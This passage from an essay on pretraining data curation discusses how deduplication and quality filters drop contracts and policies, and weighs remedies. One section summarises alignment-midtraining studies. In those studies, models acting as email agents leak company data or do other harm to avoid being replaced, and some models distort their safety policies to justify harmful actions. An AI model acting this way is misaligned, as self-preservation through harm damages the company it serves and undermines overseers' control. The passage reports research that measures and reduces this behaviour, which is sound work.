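The *FineWeb2* team objected that this recipe repeats the most-copied documents most, although those documents are generally worse. They measured how often their page filters rejected documents from duplicate clusters of each size. In French, the filters rejected both unique documents and the most-copied ones at above-average rates. The team gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate, 1 to every size with an above-average rate, and intermediate weights to the rest. Benchmark scores generally rose.

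This is a sensible way to avoid repeating spam, but it would probably leave only one copy of a very common policy template. It also relies on page filters that reject lists of short lines, so any bias in those filters affects the number of copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters higher weights but caps the weight of very large ones because they suggest spam or boilerplate.

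Repeating the surviving document cannot restore the differences between near-copies. A better option is to keep every duplicate and record which cluster it belongs to, as the software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can do. A developer could then draw twenty different leases from a cluster of 1,000.

Which version deduplication keeps also matters. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled version of each document, so it would usually keep the current version of a policy that a company has slightly revised. But if two companies have adapted the same template, a later crawl date is no reason to keep one company's terms over the other's.

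Similar choices arise when developers remove repeated passages from within documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, decide how many copies of a passage to keep from the number of times it occurs, C, and its length in characters, L:

copies kept = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C − 1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

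The formula keeps one copy of any passage that is very frequent or at least 512 characters long. It keeps 7 copies of a 256-character clause that occurs 30 times, but only 1 if the clause occurs 1,000 times. Models trained on the resulting data averaged 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 for models trained on data with one copy of every passage.

The formula penalises standard clauses much more heavily than moderately common ones. Wang and colleagues found that the most frequent passages were mainly templates, advertisements, and copyright and licence statements, and that long repeated passages were more often fixed disclaimers. Their program ignores differences in dates and prices when it matches passages, so it too can treat clauses with different rents as duplicates.

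Developers may have good reason to base the number of copies on quality scores instead, since *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that this works better than using duplicate counts alone. The paper also reports that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can beat one pass over a dataset ten times as large. If developers followed both findings with the usual classifiers, the training data would repeat the few leases that passed the filter and exclude the rest.

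### A separate cut-off for each kind of document

Quality classifiers cause the best-documented loss, and developers can reduce it without retraining the classifiers. They can decide how many tokens they want from each kind of document and then apply the classifier within each kind, so that a lease is ranked against other leases and policies rather than against encyclopaedia articles.

Wettig and colleagues used this method to select 30 billion tokens from their 200-billion-token corpus. With a single cut-off, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 5% of legal notices. Keeping legal notices at their original 0.6% share of the data would have required the top-scoring 15% of them, or 180 million tokens.

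Wettig and colleagues chose the proportions they predicted would be best for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, based on small-model experiments. They weren't trying to preserve each format's share. The table compares the original corpus, the ordinary FineWeb-Edu selection, and a selection made with the same classifier and the tuned proportions.

| | Base corpus | FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-Edu with tuned mix |
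|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 51.6 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 16.9% |
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The tuned mix raised the average score by 2.0 points with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and by 1.0 point with DCLM-fastText. It also halved the share of legal notices left by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, while the share of pages about crime and law rose. A developer who checked only the scores, or only the amount of text about law, would see an improvement.

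Neither benchmark tests whether a model can read a contract, so little in the search favored keeping contracts. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, HellaSwag rose from 56.0 to 62.5, but MMLU, which includes questions on law, went from 34.3 to 34.2. Wettig and colleagues conclude that data quality depends on the choice of tests. Tuning a mixture on tests that don't cover norms will therefore not protect text about them.

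Developers could fix this with fairly little computing, either by adding a test of obligations and permissions to the search or by setting a minimum share for legal notices and letting the search choose the rest. Wettig and colleagues' 512 small models took about 360 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, roughly as much as two of their full training runs.

Even with separate cut-offs, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would give higher scores to leases that resemble teaching material. Drawing some of each quota at random could bring in conventional leases. Giving house rules and statutes their own categories would also help, since a quota for legal notices may miss them.

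### Adding legal text, early or late

Legal collections can supply statutes, court opinions and commercial contracts, but few of the consumer terms and house rules that web filters remove. The simplest approach is to mix these collections in throughout pretraining, as Liu and colleagues did with text from Pile of Law for their 65-billion-parameter model, K2 Diamond. Developers can also give a small collection more weight by repeating it. K2 Diamond's training data included Wikipedia six times and patents three times.

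Many developers instead take an existing general model and train it further on specialised text. For *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) collected about 520 billion tokens of legal text and continued training two general models on it. This further training raised the smaller model's scores on a legal reasoning benchmark by about 7%, with similar gains in all five categories they compared.

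This is encouraging for legal training, but it doesn't show that the original models lacked the text. Colombo and colleagues point out that most of it was public and that the models had probably seen it before. More training on familiar text could explain the gain. The project, including later stages and debugging, took over 160,000 hours on AMD MI250 chips, and the finished models were slightly worse than competing models at following general instructions.

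Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example for Chinese law in *LegalOne*. Their extra stage used about 100 billion tokens, 40% from general text and 60% from legal text. They included the general text to limit forgetting. They didn't have the original model's training data, so they substituted documents that the model already predicted well.

The finished LegalOne models beat much larger general models on legal tasks, but they also went through two further stages of training on legal reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the 60 billion tokens.

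LegalOne's data could repeat the original problem. Li, Chen and colleagues list statutes, judgments, textbooks and commentaries among their legal sources, but no contracts or terms of service. They scored legal text from the web with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, discarded anything that scored below 3, and then removed near-copies with MinHash. A developer who collects more legal text and cleans it with the usual tools may get more text about rules but still have very few leases.

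Adding text late in training may also work less well than including it from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on removed subjects suggested. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained a model on documents meant to encourage compassion, cites a finding by Tice and others that such documents are somewhat less effective near the end of training. But the paper also suggests that a model may retain more of what it learned last. The best time to add contracts is unknown.

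### Documents that explain rules

Developers can also have a language model write new documents. LegalOne's data includes paraphrases of legal sources and step-by-step explanations of legal principles. Li, Chen and colleagues used a model that measures similarity between texts to discard paraphrases whose meaning seemed too far from the original. That kind of check could easily miss a paraphrase that changes "may" to "must".

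A safer method is to keep the rule's original wording and add an explanation. One addition to *TxT360* puts machine-written questions and answers at the end of each document. After a lease, these could include "May the tenant keep a dog?" and an answer that cites the relevant clause. The model would train on both the original wording and an interpretation of it, but it would also learn any mistakes in the answers.

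The most relevant experiments concern rules for the model's own conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They then trained the models on example conversations that followed the spec.

In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that the company might replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Training on both the documents and the conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither alone lowered the rate nearly as much.

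Another comparison used specs that contained the same five rules. With bare rules, one model's reasoning distorted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%. This suggests that text about rules can teach a model something the rules alone don't, so a corpus probably needs both.

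Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such training is fragile. They invented a job in which a model assigns trading runs to crews, and a seven-clause charter for doing it fairly. One clause excludes crews that have already completed three runs that week. They trained models on documents about the whole charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that required only five of the clauses.

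The models followed those five clauses almost perfectly, but so did models that had never seen the documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters). These gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions.

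In another test, the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Baines and colleagues then changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew against the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit.

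Baines and colleagues note that their methods may be worse than those of leading developers, and they ran most experiments only once. But their summary of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. The effects there tended to disappear during later reasoning training and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

These results are fairly weak evidence about rules in general. The charter had about 27 million tokens of documents per clause, far more than hardly any rule on the web has, and the experiments mostly measured whether models obey a few rules, not whether they can interpret an unfamiliar lease. The results do make it unlikely that adding contracts to a corpus would by itself make a model obedient. They also suggest that developers who generate documents about rules should include worked cases, especially for exceptions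 and prohibitions. Baines and colleagues cite research by Mayne and others in which models failed to learn negations properly from such documents.

### The costs of over-correction

Restoring duplicate contracts undoes some of the benefits of deduplication, including its large reduction in memorised text. Memorising a standard liability clause does little harm if the model can still recognise an unusual one, but memorising a tenant's name, address and rent is much worse.

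Common cleaning methods offer limited protection for personal details. Penedo and colleagues anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses in FineWeb, and Liu and colleagues describe using text patterns to find details such as IP addresses and phone numbers, but names and home addresses don't follow such regular patterns. Developers should therefore be more willing to repeat licences and website policies than signed agreements. In agreements, they could replace the parties' details with random placeholders. This might also help models learn, since Sancheti and colleagues' classifier performed better on new kinds of contract after they made the same change to its training data.

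Added rules also displace other text if the training budget is fixed. Raising legal notices from 0.2% to 0.6% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 60 billion tokens, and every other kind of text would shrink by only about 0.4%. Raising them to 2% would take 270 billion extra tokens, many of them probably near-copies. Specialised training involves larger trade-offs, and Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately gave advanced coding a lower priority.

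A less obvious drawback is that companies write most of the terms on the web, usually for their own benefit, and some of those terms are unenforceable. In the EU and the UK, for example, an unfair term in a consumer contract does not bind the consumer. A model trained on thousands of pages containing "We may change these terms at any time without notice" might tell a user that the company can do so, even where the law doesn't allow it.

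Consumer law, court decisions and regulators' guidance can correct that impression, so developers should restore them along with the terms. Labeling each document with its source may also help a model distinguish what a company claims from what a legislature has enacted. Wettig and colleagues mention work by Gao and others in which models improved when their pretraining text included information about its source.

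### Reading the rule in the prompt

One objection to all these remedies is that a model doesn't need to have seen many contracts during training, because a user can paste in the relevant one. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for this, and so are recent models' perfect scores on Xiao and Cai's corrected bankruptcy problems.

A contract rarely explains all its conventions. A lease may require the tenant to return the flat in good condition, "fair wear and tear excepted", without specifying whether a faded carpet counts as wear and tear. A clause that begins "Notwithstanding clause 4" overrides clause 4, and a capitalised "Premises" has whatever meaning the definitions give it. Readers learn these conventions from other documents and from disputes about them.

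Models could learn many of these rules from court opinions and tenants' guides, which filters remove less often than legal notices. A user could also paste in an explanation. This is a reason to keep a varied sample of contracts and text about them, but not to fill a corpus with standard clauses. Relying on pasted text also works only when there is a document to paste.

### Comparing the remedies

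| Remedy | What it recovers | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt policies and contracts from page rules | Lists of bans and lines that name a policy | More junk for later filters to catch | No test of rules |
| Repeat surviving documents | Frequency of common wording | Memorisation | Better general scores |
| Sample several documents per cluster | Differences between similar contracts | Storage, memorisation and personal data | No test of rules |
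| Set a cut-off for each kind of document | Policies and contracts that classifiers reject | A small share of other text | Better general scores, with a mix that cut legal notices |
| Add legal collections | Statutes, opinions and commercial contracts | Collection work, with a bias towards American law | Small or mixed gains on legal tests |
| Train on legal text later | Legal knowledge and vocabulary | Computing time and some general ability | About 7% on a legal benchmark |
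| Generate explanations of rules | Reasons and worked cases | Errors in the generated text | Large but fragile effects on models' own conduct |

Separate cut-offs are the best place to start. They act on the stage where Wettig and colleagues measured the loss, use text that developers already have, and have few drawbacks if the goal is only to restore the original 0.6%. Sampling several leases from each cluster is also promising because it restores differences in lease terms, which repeated copies can't do. A later stage of legal training makes more sense for developers who want a specialist legal model than for those repairing a general corpus.
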